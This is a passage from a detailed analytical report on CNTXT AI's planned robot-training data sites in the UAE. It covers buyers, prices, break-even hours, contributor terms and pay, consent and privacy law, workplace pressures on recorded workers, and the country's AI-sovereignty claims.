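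A large network is also easier to copy than a building full of robots. JD.com, a Chinese e-commerce firm, has launched a project to pay 100,000 of its staff and 500,000 other people to record their movements, according to The Economist. It plans to collect 10 million hours over two years. That is less than 17 hours per person, so the target is plausible if most of them take part. JD.com can also record in warehouses it already runs.

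CNTXT's 500 partner companies may be more valuable than its contributors, because workplace recordings appear to be scarcer. If each partner supplied 20 accepted hours, CNTXT would have 10,000 hours, slightly more than Claru reports for its whole workplace programme. A hotel could produce 20 hours in a few days. The partners could also become customers for robots, unlike most of the home contributors. All of this depends on how many of the 500 have agreed to recording, which CNTXT has not disclosed.

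### Who buys robot data

The natural buyers are companies that build robots or the models that control them. Few suppliers name their customers, but Mecka, a Toronto start-up that pays people to film themselves at work, is an exception. Upstarts Media's *This Startup Wants To Record Your Chores To Train Robots Better* reports that the home robot company 1X Technologies used Mecka's recordings of household movements for a model that predicts how scenes will change. Mecka also claimed contracts with several of America's 100 largest companies but wouldn't name them.

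Many robot makers collect data themselves. Tesla reportedly trains its humanoids in its own warehouses, which saves the cost of a separate site. Figure, 1X and Apptronik run internal programmes in which operators steer the companies' robots, according to Claru (2026). Yan notes in *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* that Figure has also committed to gathering more than 100,000 hours of video of people.

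1X appears on both lists, which suggests how companies divide the work. A robot maker has its own machines and engineers and can change a task as soon as a policy fails, so an outside site adds little unless it is cheaper. Recording people in thousands of homes requires recruitment, payments and checking, which a robot maker may be happy to outsource. Generalist's use of three outside suppliers fits this pattern. If other companies behave the same way, demand for CNTXT's videos of people will be stronger than demand for teleoperated recordings from its new sites. Smaller companies without a laboratory, or foreign companies that want to test robots in the Gulf, are more likely customers for the sites.

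The Economist cites an estimate that a robot able to do a wide range of daily tasks will need 100 million hours of training data. Notebookcheck reports that the industry has only about 500,000 hours, but that figure must exclude a lot of data, since Generalist alone has trained a model on more than half a million hours of recordings of people. The 100 million hours is an estimate of need, and nobody has ordered that much data. Buyers will want less if training methods improve.

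### Prices

Suppliers rarely publish their prices, but Robotics Center does. Its guide *What to Look For in a Robot Data Provider* gives typical prices of $150 to $500 per operator hour, or $15 to $200 per demonstration. These are a seller's figures, and large customers may negotiate lower ones.

The company's estimated costs are much lower than its prices. According to Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, a practised operator can make 30 to 60 usable demonstrations an hour on a familiar task, and labour for 500 of them costs $800 to $1,200, including supervision. That is about $2 per demonstration, compared with a selling price of at least $15. The difference has to cover the robots, the premises, labelling and the time spent setting up unfamiliar tasks. It might also leave a large profit, which would soon attract competitors.

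Teleoperated training in China costs 500 to 700 yuan (about $74 to $104) an hour, Corey Chan of the bank HSBC told The Economist. None of the Chinese reports gives a selling price. Chen Yishi, who runs the robotics company Joyful Embodied, told China Daily (2026) that good training data was "already priced by the hour" but didn't name a figure. Joyful plans a site in Fujian where robots will work around the clock. At more than 3,000 square metres, it would be slightly larger than CNTXT's.

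Video of people is cheaper to collect. Chinese companies offer about 20 yuan ($3) an hour to people who record everyday tasks using sensors but no robot, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. American start-ups have offered $10 to $150, according to Entrepreneur. A supplier's selling price has to cover these payments as well as checking and labelling.

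### Rival suppliers and useless footage

Investors are funding companies that do much the same thing as CNTXT. Humyn Labs, founded in early 2026, announced $47 million in funding on 18 November, the day before Al Bayan reported CNTXT's investment. *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that $26 million of this was equity and $21 million was debt. Humyn has up to 200,000 hours of household video from head-mounted cameras. It also sells speech data in Arabic and other languages, so it competes with CNTXT's older business too.

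CNTXT's own $60 million round was larger, but it has to fund Arabic speech models and other products as well as robot data. Humyn will have to repay its debt whether or not its data sells, which may push it to accept low prices.

Mecka raised $8 million in the summer of 2025, when it had over 30,000 hours of video, which it believed was the largest collection of its kind. By late 2026, Humyn reported having nearly seven times as much and Claru over eleven times as much. A supplier that competes on volume can evidently lose its lead within a year or so.

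Several investors and founders contacted by Upstarts Media doubted that Mecka's business would work. They thought it cost too much to run and that robot companies' needs were too specialised and changed too quickly for outsiders to meet. The founder of a robotics AI company, who asked not to be named, received pitches for such businesses daily and called the category "entirely uninteresting". Animesh Garg, a Georgia Tech professor who advises Mecka, replied that ordinary workers' recordings include the dull steps that online how-to videos leave out, and are more useful than footage of a researcher folding one T-shirt a hundred times.

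These exchanges took place before GEN-1, whose results showed that recordings of people can teach robots useful skills. Those results have reduced doubts about whether such data works, but there is now more doubt that any one supplier's data is special. In *The view from Skeleton Coast*, von Csefalvay (2026) writes that egocentric video now exists on a vast scale and that almost nobody selling it can explain what it is for. PrismaX's *Not All Robotics Data Is Created Equal* similarly complains that buyers often pay before deciding what they want to train. Both have something to sell, since von Csefalvay was about to release a dataset and PrismaX is a supplier.

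Corso and Cowan (2026) go further in *AI models are choking on junk data*, arguing that useless data could hold back physical AI altogether. Corso co-founded a company that makes data management tools, and Cowan's firm invested in it. Their main example is OpenAI's decision to close its video app Sora, which they attribute to junk data without giving evidence. AgiBot's comparison of checked and unchecked recordings is better evidence for the narrower claim that robots trained on poor recordings perform worse.

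To answer these doubts, CNTXT would have to offer something competitors lack, plausibly its access to workplaces in the Gulf. Hotels there differ from American homes in layout, equipment and staff routines, and a robot maker hoping to sell to them has few other sources of recordings. But the market for such recordings is smaller than the one CNTXT's chief executive describes.

### What $300 million in committed revenue means

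*Committed revenue* is money that customers have promised to pay under contracts, though the supplier may not yet have done the work, sent the invoice or received payment. A company records ordinary revenue as it delivers what it sold. Committed revenue isn't a standard accounting measure, so companies have some freedom in defining it.

Suppose a customer signs a five-year agreement to buy up to $10 million of data, with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million. A cautious company would count $2 million as committed, while an optimistic one might count all $10 million. Either company might earn only a few hundred thousand dollars from the agreement in the first year.

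CNTXT's figure of $300 million covers data products, AI models and physical AI training, according to CairoScene. That averages at most $1.2 million for each of its 250 or more customers, though a few large contracts probably account for much of it. CNTXT hasn't disclosed the length of the contracts, whether customers can cancel them, how much it has already earned or how much involves robots. CairoScene presents the $300 million as a total, which would average $60 million a year if spread over five years. Khaberni's Arabic headline uses a word that can mean "rate", which would suggest $300 million a year.

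Robotics may account for a small share of CNTXT's business. The company's office near San Francisco will serve American companies and government agencies that need AI infrastructure and expertise for projects in the Middle East, which is different from selling recordings to robot makers. Physical AI is also the newest of CNTXT's three business lines.

### How many hours would recover $50 million

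The number of hours CNTXT must sell to recover its investment is

*N* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

where *F* is the investment, *p* the price of an accepted hour and *c* the cost of collecting it. Assume that CNTXT spends the full $50 million and that each accepted hour costs $90, the middle of HSBC's range for China. The prices below come from Robotics Center. The example applies its hourly prices to accepted hours, which is cautious, because customers who pay for operators' time also pay for failed attempts. For the price per demonstration, it uses the 95-second average of Allshire and colleagues' recordings.

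| Price of an accepted hour | Left after collection | Hours to sell | Time at Wuhan's output (30,000 hours a year) | Time at the imagined 100-station site's output (192,000 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $570 ($15 per demonstration) | $480 | 104,000 | 3.5 years | 6.5 months |
| $500 | $410 | 122,000 | 4.1 years | 7.6 months |
| $150 | $60 | 833,000 | 28 years | 4.3 years |

If CNTXT sold its data at $500 an hour, it could recover its investment before the robots wore out, even if its output were as modest as Wuhan's. At $150 an hour, it would need a much more productive site. If competition from subsidised centres pushed the price down to $100, it would have to sell 5 million hours to break even.

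At a price of $500, collection costs have little effect on the number of hours needed. Moving from the bottom of HSBC's cost range to the top raises it from 117,000 to 126,000. At $150, the same change raises it from 658,000 to nearly 1.1 million, which would give CNTXT a strong reason to hire cheaper operators or reject fewer recordings.

HSBC's estimate may include some spending on robots and space that the $50 million already covers, in which case the example overstates the hours needed. But the example leaves out sales staff, interest and replacement robots, which would raise the hours needed. Placing robots with businesses might earn back some of the money.

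At these two hourly prices, CNTXT would need total sales of $61 million or $125 million. The contracts it has signed could cover the investment if between a fifth and about two-fifths of its committed revenue came from robot recordings with similar profit margins.

CNTXT could also try to recover the money by selling its contributors' videos. If it kept $5 from each accepted hour after paying the contributor and the reviewers, it would have to sell 10 million hours, as many as JD.com hopes to collect in two years. Its 100,000 contributors would need to supply an average of 100 accepted hours each, about nine times the average in Claru's household programme.

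## Pay, consent and privacy for the people recorded

CNTXT's *KLKT App — Terms and Conditions*, last modified in July 2026, gives the company all rights in a recording once it accepts the recording, and the contributor can't take them back. Where a country's law doesn't allow such a transfer, CNTXT gets an exclusive, worldwide and permanent licence instead. In both cases, it can edit the recording, sell it to any number of customers and use it in ways neither side has thought of yet.

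The contributor receives one payment and gives up any right to be named or to object to later uses. This still applies if they close their account. The terms also treat recordings as confidential, so a contributor who posted their own washing-up video online might be breaking the contract.

A company that sells training data has to assure its customers that nobody will reclaim it. A permanent non-exclusive licence would give them that assurance and leave contributors free to sell the same video elsewhere, so exclusivity mainly protects the value of CNTXT's library.

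### Accepted and rejected work

According to EconoTimes, CNTXT says that its staff review submissions and that it pays for accepted hours. The terms are consistent with this, but they let CNTXT alone decide which recordings to accept and let it add its own criteria. It can reject a recording because it already has enough of the same task, so a contributor could follow every instruction and earn nothing. The terms set out no way to appeal other than arbitration.

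CNTXT doesn't pay for rejected work and has no duty to delete it. Ownership passes to CNTXT only when it accepts a recording, so a rejected one probably still belongs to the contributor. But the terms don't clearly stop CNTXT from using rejected recordings under the back-up licence, and the app's privacy policy sets no retention period for them. CNTXT could resolve this by promising to delete rejected recordings within a month.

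CNTXT AI's recruitment page promises payment for every accepted submission and "no minimum-balance games", but the app's terms allow a minimum payout threshold. If CNTXT closes someone's account, the terms also let the company choose whether to pay for work it has already accepted. CNTXT may never have used either power.

Disputes go to arbitration in the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone whose own law governs the contract. The proceedings are in English, and the arbitrator can make one side pay the other's legal costs, so someone in Beirut with a $60 claim would be unwise to pursue it. CNTXT limits its liability to what it paid the contributor in the previous six months, or $100 if it paid nothing, but the contributor has to cover CNTXT's losses from their recordings with no limit.

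### Consent that is hard to withdraw

CNTXT told Al Bayan that it records people with their consent. This must be true of KLKT in the everyday sense, since contributors strap the phones to their own heads. But agreeing to record isn't the same as giving consent that can later be withdrawn. Under CNTXT's *KLKT App — Privacy Policy*, the company trains models on recordings because its contract with the contributor allows it. It sells recordings on the ground of its "legitimate interests", meaning it has weighed its own needs against those of the people recorded. It asks for separate consent only for voice samples and marketing.

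A contributor can still object or ask CNTXT to erase a recording. If a model has already been trained on the recording, CNTXT offers to stop using it and to leave it out of future training sets, because removing one person's contribution from a trained model may be impossible. A customer that has bought a copy decides how to use it. CNTXT's customer agreements are supposed to require cooperation with such requests, but CNTXT hasn't published any of these agreements.

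The policy cites Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, the UAE's main data protection law, as the law it follows. As passed, this law forbids companies to process personal data without consent unless an exception applies, such as when the processing is needed for a contract with the person. Unlike European law, it has no general exception for a company's legitimate interests, though the UAE can add exceptions by regulation. CNTXT's stated ground for selling recordings therefore looks doubtful under the federal law. CNTXT could argue that the sale is part of its contract with the contributor, but that wouldn't cover other people in the video, who haven't signed anything.

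The regulations under the 2021 law seem to have been incomplete in July 2026. CNTXT promises in its policy to confirm its safeguards for sending data abroad once the regulations' transfer mechanism is final. This affects every KLKT contributor, because CNTXT stores the recordings mainly in Mumbai and may sell them in other countries. CNTXT's *Training data, built to your spec* promises customers hosting and processing "in region", which presumably refers to the customers' own projects. The law gives companies six months to comply once the regulations are out. Until then, contributors may have legal rights that no authority enforces.

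Two financial free zones, ADGM and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), have their own data protection laws, which are closer to the European model. King & Spalding's *Your Rights* lists access, erasure and withdrawal of consent among the rights under the DIFC's 2020 law. Neither zone's law is likely to govern KLKT. CNTXT's *Privacy Policy* for its wider business names the federal law, Dubai's data law and the rules of the International Free Zone Authority, which licenses ordinary companies in Dubai. Choosing ADGM law for the contract doesn't make the company subject to ADGM's data protection law.

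### What the work pays

CNTXT doesn't publish KLKT's rates. Its recruitment page describes the work as extra income, not a full salary, with pay that depends on the project.

The best first-hand account of similar work is *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* (Rogers, 2026). Reece Rogers, a Wired writer, earned $21.55 in a week on three other platforms. Luel rejected his five-minute dishwashing video because his hands were visible in 83% of the sampled frames, below the required 95%, but later accepted it and paid 55 cents. Kled, which pays nothing until a user has uploaded 100 items, paid him $1 for nine videos and 97 holiday photos. Waffle Video paid the remaining $20 for 125 clips of about 20 seconds each. At its rate of $25 an hour, that is 48 minutes of video, which he recorded over a few days. Rogers told NPR that he had tied his shoes perhaps 20 times and ended the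 week feeling like the robot himself (transcript in KAZU's *He filmed himself doing household tasks*, 2026).

Pay depends heavily on location. Freelancer's *Data Collector Egocentric Video* offers Americans more than Latin Americans for the same recordings. OpenTrain AI's *Egocentric Video Data Collection Specialist* lists higher pay for recording in workplaces than in kitchens, probably because fewer people can film in workplaces. Handshake's *Get Paid to Record Everyday Household Tasks* carries an unnamed company's American advert, which excludes residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois. The advert gives no reason, but all three states have laws on biometric data.

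Other rates come from press reports. Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* describes contractors in more than 50 countries who film housework for the start-up Micro1. In New York, MicroAGI offers free apartment cleaning through its app Shift in return for recording the cleaning, according to Tech Brew's *The next AI gold rush is your laundry pile*. A reporter for The Free Press tried the service and asked what the cleaners earned. AskFuzz's *Indian workers train AI robots* repeats AFP's interviews with people who record in southern India.

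| Work | Place | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning with a camera on (Shift) | New York | About $30 per hour worked | The Free Press |
| Set movements (Waffle Video) | United States | $25 per hour of video | Rogers |
| Housework (Micro1) | Over 50 countries | About $15 an hour | Humanoid Guide |
| Housework | United States, except three states | $10 per approved hour | Handshake |
| Workplace tasks | Latin America and elsewhere | $8 to $12 an hour | OpenTrain AI |
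| Housework and workplace tasks | United States / Latin America | $8 / $5 an hour, plus $100 after 100 hours | Freelancer |
| Any hands-on activity (Luel) | Worldwide | $6.60 per hour of video | Rogers |
| Housework | Latin America | $6 per accepted hour | OpenTrain AI |
| Housework | Chennai, India | 250 rupees (about $3) an hour | AskFuzz |
| Everyday tasks (KLKT) | Varies | Unpublished, per accepted hour | CNTXT AI |

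An accepted hour takes more than an hour to produce. If *R* is the rate per accepted hour, *a* the share of recordings accepted and *u* the unpaid hours of preparation and uploading per hour recorded, the effective hourly wage is

*w* = *Ra* / (1 + *u*)

Suppose a contributor earns $10 per accepted hour, the company accepts 80% of the recordings, and each hour of filming takes another half hour to set up, check and upload. The effective wage is $10 × 0.8 / 1.5, or $5.33 an hour. This is below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25, which doesn't apply to independent contractors. If the company accepts only half the recordings, the wage falls to $3.33.

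If the dishes needed washing anyway, the contributor gives up only the extra half hour and earns $8 for it, or $16 an hour. But a household produces only so many dirty dishes. Someone who wants ten paid hours a week will soon be washing clean plates or tying the same shoes again, and will earn the lower rate for that time.

Companies can take on more of these costs. Shift's cleaners are paid for their time, even if the video turns out badly. According to *Egocentric Video Capture Specialist*, Claru pays only for accepted hours but ships the cameras free. KLKT's terms require contributors to pay for their own equipment unless CNTXT agrees otherwise in advance.

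CNTXT has also advertised for collectors who would work on site. CNTXT's *Robotics Data Collector* (2026), posted in May, describes a part-time job in Albany, New York, whose duties include helping to operate humanoid or mobile robots, calibrating sensors and checking the recordings. CNTXT also sought a part-time collector for similar work in Riyadh, with no experience required, and its *Robotics Data Collector (Lebanon)* lists a full-time job in Beirut. These adverts make it more likely that some of the robot facilities CNTXT mentioned in October are outside the UAE.

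CNTXT hasn't published the terms for operators at its UAE sites. The Riyadh advert gives no wage, and the $35 to $47 an hour shown with the Albany advert is the job site's estimate. CNTXT's careers page describes payment per accepted hour. If that also applies to collectors on site, they could lose pay because of a faulty sensor or a colleague's mistake.

### Recording inside a factory or hotel

An employee may find it harder to refuse recording than a person at home, who can just not open the app. Al Bayan reports that UAE companies can take part in CNTXT's network by supplying data from their daily operations, which suggests that CNTXT makes its agreement with the employer. CNTXT hasn't published such an agreement. It says it pays for accepted hours, without specifying whether the money goes to the worker or the employer.

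A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, found that Indian factories received money for recordings of their workers, many of whom didn't fully know what would happen to the recordings. At a garment factory outside Delhi, personnel staff told tailors that their head-mounted cameras would show prospective clients the quality of the work and lead to pay rises, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). A young tailor, Ankush Yadav, and his friends suspected that the recordings were really for AI. They prised the cameras open, put the memory cards into their phones and found that the devices had recorded everything they said as well as their hands.

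Managers could also use some of the footage to supervise the people in it. The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back* describes a start-up, Egolab.AI, that presents its cameras as a tool for "productivity analysis". Files in builddotai's *Egocentric-100K*, a large set of factory recordings, have codes for the factory and the worker. The codes help researchers check how varied the data is, but a manager who knew which code belonged to whom could compare people's speed. In May 2026 India was investigating such practices, according to OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

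None of these reports covers CNTXT or the UAE, but a hotel cleaner in Dubai may be in a weaker position than a tailor in Delhi. Most private-sector employees in the UAE are foreigners whose residence is usually sponsored by their employer. If they lose the job, they have a limited time to find another sponsor or leave the country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) lists allegations of intimidation, wage theft and withheld identity documents at a solar project in the UAE. Nothing links those allegations to CNTXT's partners, but fear of similar treatment might make some migrant workers hesitate to refuse a manager.

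The UAE's labour law, Federal Decree-Law No. 33 of 2021, forbids employers to use threats or penalties to make someone work against their will. An employee could argue that producing robot data is a service outside their job. The employer could reply that wearing a camera is an ordinary instruction, and the 2021 text has no rule on this. The employer could also end the contract with notice and give a reason other than the employee's refusal.

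Data protection law may not help much either. The federal law's 2021 definition of consent requires it to be specific, clear and unambiguous but, unlike the European definition, not freely given, so a form signed in front of a manager might be enough. Later amendments or regulations may have made this stricter. The applicable law also depends on location. A hotel on Al Maryah Island in Abu Dhabi is inside ADGM, which has its own employment and data protection rules, while one a few kilometres away comes under the federal laws.

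An employee can't refuse in private, because the manager can see who is wearing a camera. CNTXT could reduce the pressure to agree by recording in separate sessions outside normal shifts and paying the worker directly, so that the employer would lose nothing if the worker refused.

### Guests, colleagues and family

KLKT contributors must record in a controlled environment and keep everyone else out of the picture. If another adult might appear, the contributor must get that person's consent through the app and obscure their face before submitting the video. This editing is additional unpaid work. The terms prohibit any footage of children and any visible documents or screens.

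A busy restaurant couldn't follow CNTXT's recording rules, and even an empty hotel room could be a problem, because a guest may have left a passport or a prescription on the desk. CNTXT justifies processing data about bystanders on the assumption that they appear only in recordings from "a home or private environment", yet its data services page describes contributors who also record at work. The company must either have different, unpublished rules for its partners or ask people to work under rules that many workplaces can't meet.

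Bystanders can write to CNTXT and ask it to delete the footage, but they need to describe roughly when and where it was recorded, so they have to know it exists. CNTXT doesn't notify them itself. It relies on the contributor to tell them and on a privacy policy inside an app that a bystander such as a hotel guest has no reason to open.

The terms also place the legal risk on contributors, who are responsible for knowing and obeying local laws on recording. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law can make it a crime to photograph people without their consent. Someone in Dubai who filmed a neighbour by mistake could face prosecution and have to compensate CNTXT.

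Other companies do more of this work themselves. Humaid Tech's *EgoViz-120* (2026) describes a public dataset in which every face is automatically blurred, including those in the background. The Indian home-services company Pronto records only customers who opt in, according to *AI companies will pay for robot training data*, but the recording still caused a backlash, and rivals insisted they had never recorded inside homes to train AI.

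CNTXT's imitation homes and workplaces would avoid most of these problems because nobody lives or stays in them, and everyone present could sign an agreement beforehand. Mock rooms offer less variety than real workplaces but protect other people's privacy much better.

### Extra income and lost work

For many people, recording chores is a good way to earn extra money. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old in Chennai, asked AFP, "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" According to Rogers, self-employed workers in India make about $125 a month on average. At about $3 an hour, a person would earn that in about 42 hours of recording. KLKT is free to join and contributors can stop when they like, so those who find the pay too low lose little by trying it.

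Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that vendors agreed to record their work knowing that the footage would train robots, and that several said the company had told them the robots might eventually do their kind of work. Some workers still have doubts. Ponni, a 55-year-old who wore a camera while making the flower garlands she relies on for a living, expects trouble for the next generation in the trade, according to LatestLY's *A Camera on the Forehead for USD 3 an Hour* (2026). Ravi Shankar, whose data company Objectways profits from the recordings, told AFP that robots are supposed to take over some jobs so that people can do better things.

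The objection is that workers receive one small payment for skills that companies can then use indefinitely. Waffle Video partly addresses this by paying contributors again when another customer licenses their clips. KLKT's terms require no such payment, however many times CNTXT sells a recording.

Repeat payments would be fairer, but they wouldn't replace a lost job. Suppose a cleaner recorded ten hours of a 500,000-hour dataset, and robot makers later shared $10 million among everyone in it according to hours supplied. The cleaner would receive $200. Refusing to record wouldn't protect the job either, because the dataset would hardly change without those ten hours. If the robots work, cleaners who never wore a camera will also lose jobs, and they will have earned nothing from the recordings. Only employers and governments could do much about that, by retraining or supporting people who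 lose their work.

CNTXT could at least be as open with its contributors as the company in Bengaluru was with the vendors. KLKT's recruitment page invites people to record everyday tasks and says their submissions will train AI models. Neither that page nor the app's terms mention robots, so contributors have to read the privacy policy to learn about them.

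## What the facilities could do for the UAE

The National asked Mohammad Abu Sheikh whether the planned sites would support the UAE's AI sovereignty goals. According to EconoTimes, he replied, "Absolutely 100 per cent."

*AI sovereignty* is a country's control over the data, models, computing and skills on which its AI depends. A country can have a lot of control over one of these and little over another. The UAE can afford plenty of advanced AI chips, for example, but the American government has a say in how many it gets.

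CNTXT uses "sovereignty" differently in its marketing. In its June funding release, printed by Wamda (2026), the company offers customers "full sovereignty over their data". This promise applies to each customer, wherever it is based. If an American robot maker bought recordings of hotel work in Dubai and had full sovereignty over its copy, the UAE would have none over that copy.

### Who would control the recordings

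CNTXT has published some of the relevant facts for its phone app, KLKT, but very few for the sites.

| Question | KLKT recordings | Recordings made at the UAE sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns them? | CNTXT, once it accepts them | Undisclosed; probably CNTXT or the customer that ordered them |
| Where does CNTXT store them? | Mainly in Mumbai | Undisclosed |
| Who may buy them? | AI, robotics and technology companies in any country | Undisclosed |
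| Who trains models on them? | CNTXT and its customers | Undisclosed |
| Where does the equipment come from? | Contributors use their own phones | Undisclosed for both robots and chips |

Ownership is the strongest part of Abu Sheikh's claim. CNTXT is a UAE company, so the UAE can regulate what it does with its library. But a foreign company could get the recordings by buying CNTXT, because CNTXT's privacy policy for the app lets it pass personal data to a successor in a sale or merger. AI71, the state-created company that invested in June, might object to such a sale, but nobody has published how many votes it has.

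Storage would be the easiest part to fix. CNTXT can move the app's recordings out of India by changing its cloud region and updating the policy, and it could keep recordings from the sites in Abu Dhabi from the start.

CNTXT has less control over a recording after selling it, because each customer decides what to do with its own copy. A robot maker can train new models on the same thousand hours for years, whereas a country that buys oil burns it and has to buy more. When it comes to control, it is therefore misleading to say that "Data is the new oil", as the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, did in 2018 (DW, *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy*, 2026).

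CNTXT says on its careers page that it trains models on the data it collects, but the models it has announced handle Arabic speech, and it has not announced one that controls robots. A good robot-control model trained in the UAE would be much better evidence of sovereignty than a large collection of recordings, because the country could improve its robots without waiting for a foreign supplier.

The equipment is the weakest part of the claim. CNTXT has built AI platforms for its customers with the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and AWS, according to Middle East AI News' *CNTXT AI raises $60 million to deploy sovereign AI globally*. The robots could well be Chinese, since Chinese makers sell humanoids cheaply and in large numbers. Few countries could equip such a site entirely with their own products, so it would be unfair to single out CNTXT, but "100 per cent" is an exaggeration.

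### Selling to American companies

CairoScene reported that, according to CNTXT, demand for its products comes mainly from American companies. If those companies also buy most of the data from the facilities, recordings of work in the UAE would mostly improve robots designed and owned in the United States.

Selling recordings abroad could still benefit the UAE. Unless a contract is exclusive, CNTXT can sell a recording to a buyer in California and still let an Abu Dhabi university use it. The UAE also has few robot makers, so a supplier that sold only to them would probably never recover its investment, and there would be no library of recordings for anyone in the country to use.

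Selling abroad can also build skills. Foreign customers will reject recordings from badly calibrated cameras or careless operators, so the staff will have to learn to do better. People who can keep robots running and get usable data from them are harder to find than the robots themselves. Some of the staff would later move to local laboratories or start companies.

Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that AI developers in the region still depend heavily on foreign models and tests, which leaves it "a consumer rather than a primary producer". CNTXT's facilities would at least make the UAE a producer of robotics data, which foreign developers need. The risk is that the country would export the data and import the finished robots, as oil countries have often exported crude and imported plastics.

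The sales bring bargaining power only if customers can't easily buy elsewhere. Suppose a robot maker buys 50,000 hours from CNTXT at $150 an hour, and a rival offers equally useful recordings at $170. If CNTXT refused to sell, the robot maker would pay an extra $1 million, which is too little to make any government change its policy. Ordinary household video gives CNTXT very little leverage, because several competitors already sell it in bulk.

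Access to workplaces could give the UAE more bargaining power. A company that wants to sell cleaning robots to Gulf hotels has to test them in those hotels or in realistic replicas. If CNTXT controlled most of that access, it could ask for something in return, such as local repair workshops or the right to use the resulting data. But the hotels could deal with the robot maker directly, and CNTXT might prefer a higher price to a workshop that mainly benefits the country.

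### The robotics the UAE already has

The UAE's best-known robotics laboratory is TII's joint laboratory with Nvidia. It opened in September 2025 as Nvidia's first AI technology centre in the Middle East, according to Al Arabiya's *Nvidia, Abu Dhabi institute launch joint AI and research lab* (2025). Khaleej Times' *Inside Abu Dhabi's Nvidia lab* describes engineers testing robotic arms that adapt to changes in manufacturing and four-legged robots that inspect desert sites. The work combines TII's Falcon language models with Thor, an Nvidia chip for robots.

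CNTXT could help with part of this work. Recordings of people or robots handling objects might help with the arms. The laboratory also wants to develop humanlike robots for work and daily life, and these would need practice in homes. A mock hotel room would be of almost no use for the desert robots, because their main difficulty is crossing sand and rubble, and simulation already works fairly well for walking.

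Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, has a Robot Learning Laboratory. In a job advert titled *Robotics Engineer*, the university seeks someone to turn research into working robot platforms there. It could train a policy on a random sample of CNTXT's recordings and publish the result, even if it is bad. It would have to let outsiders repeat the test because, according to DW, independent researchers have said the performance of K2 Think, a reasoning model the university launched in 2025, was overstated.

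The contractor Innovo and the American robotics company FieldAI have already put robots to work on Dubai building sites, starting with Ghaf Woods, a $462 million housing development, according to Zawya's *Innovo, FieldAI deploy general-purpose robots at Mideast building sites*. This is encouraging for CNTXT because it shows that a local business will let general-purpose robots onto its premises. It is also a warning, because FieldAI found a Gulf customer without CNTXT's help, and robots that are already working can collect their own data.

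*Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape* (Essaid, 2026) reports that LinkerBot, a Chinese maker of robotic hands, is also exploring partnerships in the UAE. LinkerBot would be a natural partner for CNTXT, because it needs recordings of fine finger movements and CNTXT needs hands that can reproduce them. Neither company has announced a deal with the other.

Lianhe Sowell, a Chinese maker of industrial robots, plans a much larger project, a $132.5 million plant in the UAE that would make thousands of robots a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Lianhe Sowell to Set Up $132.5 Million Robotics Facility in the UAE*. It also plans a centre for robotics training and certification. A domestic factory would do more than CNTXT's sites to reduce the country's dependence on imported robots, although the designs would still be Chinese. But Lianhe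 Sowell would put up only 20% of the money, so the plant depends on its partner ECI, which is expected to provide the rest through secured credit.

Dubai may also get a public research centre. Expo City Dubai and Heriot-Watt University have proposed a "UAE Robotarium" that would help robotics start-ups develop and sell their technology, according to Dubai Media Office. Start-ups there would need rooms to test robots in. They could rent time at CNTXT's sites, or the Robotarium could build its own rooms and compete with CNTXT.

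According to The National's summary of the interview by Combs, Abu Sheikh said the facilities will put the UAE ahead. They wouldn't put it ahead of China, which has more than 70 training centres, but they could give it a lead over its neighbours. That lead may be short, because CNTXT AI has also advertised for a robot data collector in Riyadh.

### Government support

Neither EconoTimes nor Al Bayan mentions a government programme, contract or subsidy for the sites, but this is weak evidence that there is none. A free zone could offer cheap rent, or a ministry could order recordings, without the press reporting it, and CNTXT has government customers for its other products. The government could also justify such support under its national AI strategy, which runs to 2031.

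Government funding would make the business safer, as it has for many of China's centres, and could strengthen the sovereignty claim. If the government paid for a tenth of the recorded hours, it could require CNTXT to store those recordings in the UAE and give copies to TII and the universities. Without such a contract, CNTXT has no obvious reason to favour a local laboratory over a foreign customer that pays more.

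### Money, people and workplaces

Money is not the main obstacle in the UAE. The country says it has put more than $147 billion into AI since 2024, according to Space Daily, though up to $58 billion of that is for a data centre in France, so the domestic total may be much smaller. CNTXT's maximum budget of $50 million is about one three-thousandth of the $147 billion. If the first site succeeds, a second would probably be easy to fund.

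Electricity shouldn't be a problem for CNTXT either. A hundred robots drawing a kilowatt each would use 0.1 megawatts, while the planned computing campus in Abu Dhabi is meant to reach 5,000 megawatts. Government and technology leaders said in November that the pace of the UAE's AI construction would depend on coordinating power, security and system design, according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026), but they were talking about computing centres.

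The UAE's workplaces are a better reason to choose the country. Hotels, warehouses, hospitals and building sites are a short drive from one another, and experiments on robot learning suggest that recording in many places matters more than recording many times in one place. Because workers come from many countries, they may fold a sheet or stack a tray in different ways. That variety could help too, but the experiments varied places and objects and did not test the effect of workers' backgrounds.

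CNTXT could also use its experience with Arabic. The written instructions in most robot datasets are in English, but a hotel in Abu Dhabi may want a robot that understands a supervisor speaking Gulf Arabic. CNTXT could label the same recordings in both languages fairly cheaply, and few of its competitors could do this equally well.

Specialists are harder to find. UAE salaries compete with those in Silicon Valley, but a 2026 Atlantic Council report cited by DW found that the country had not reached the top tier for AI engineers. Abu Salem also points to the region's reliance on expatriate experts and foreign universities. Many expatriates stay for decades, but if the engineers who run CNTXT's robots leave after a few years, the UAE will lose much of the skill that the sites are meant to build.

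### The Iran war

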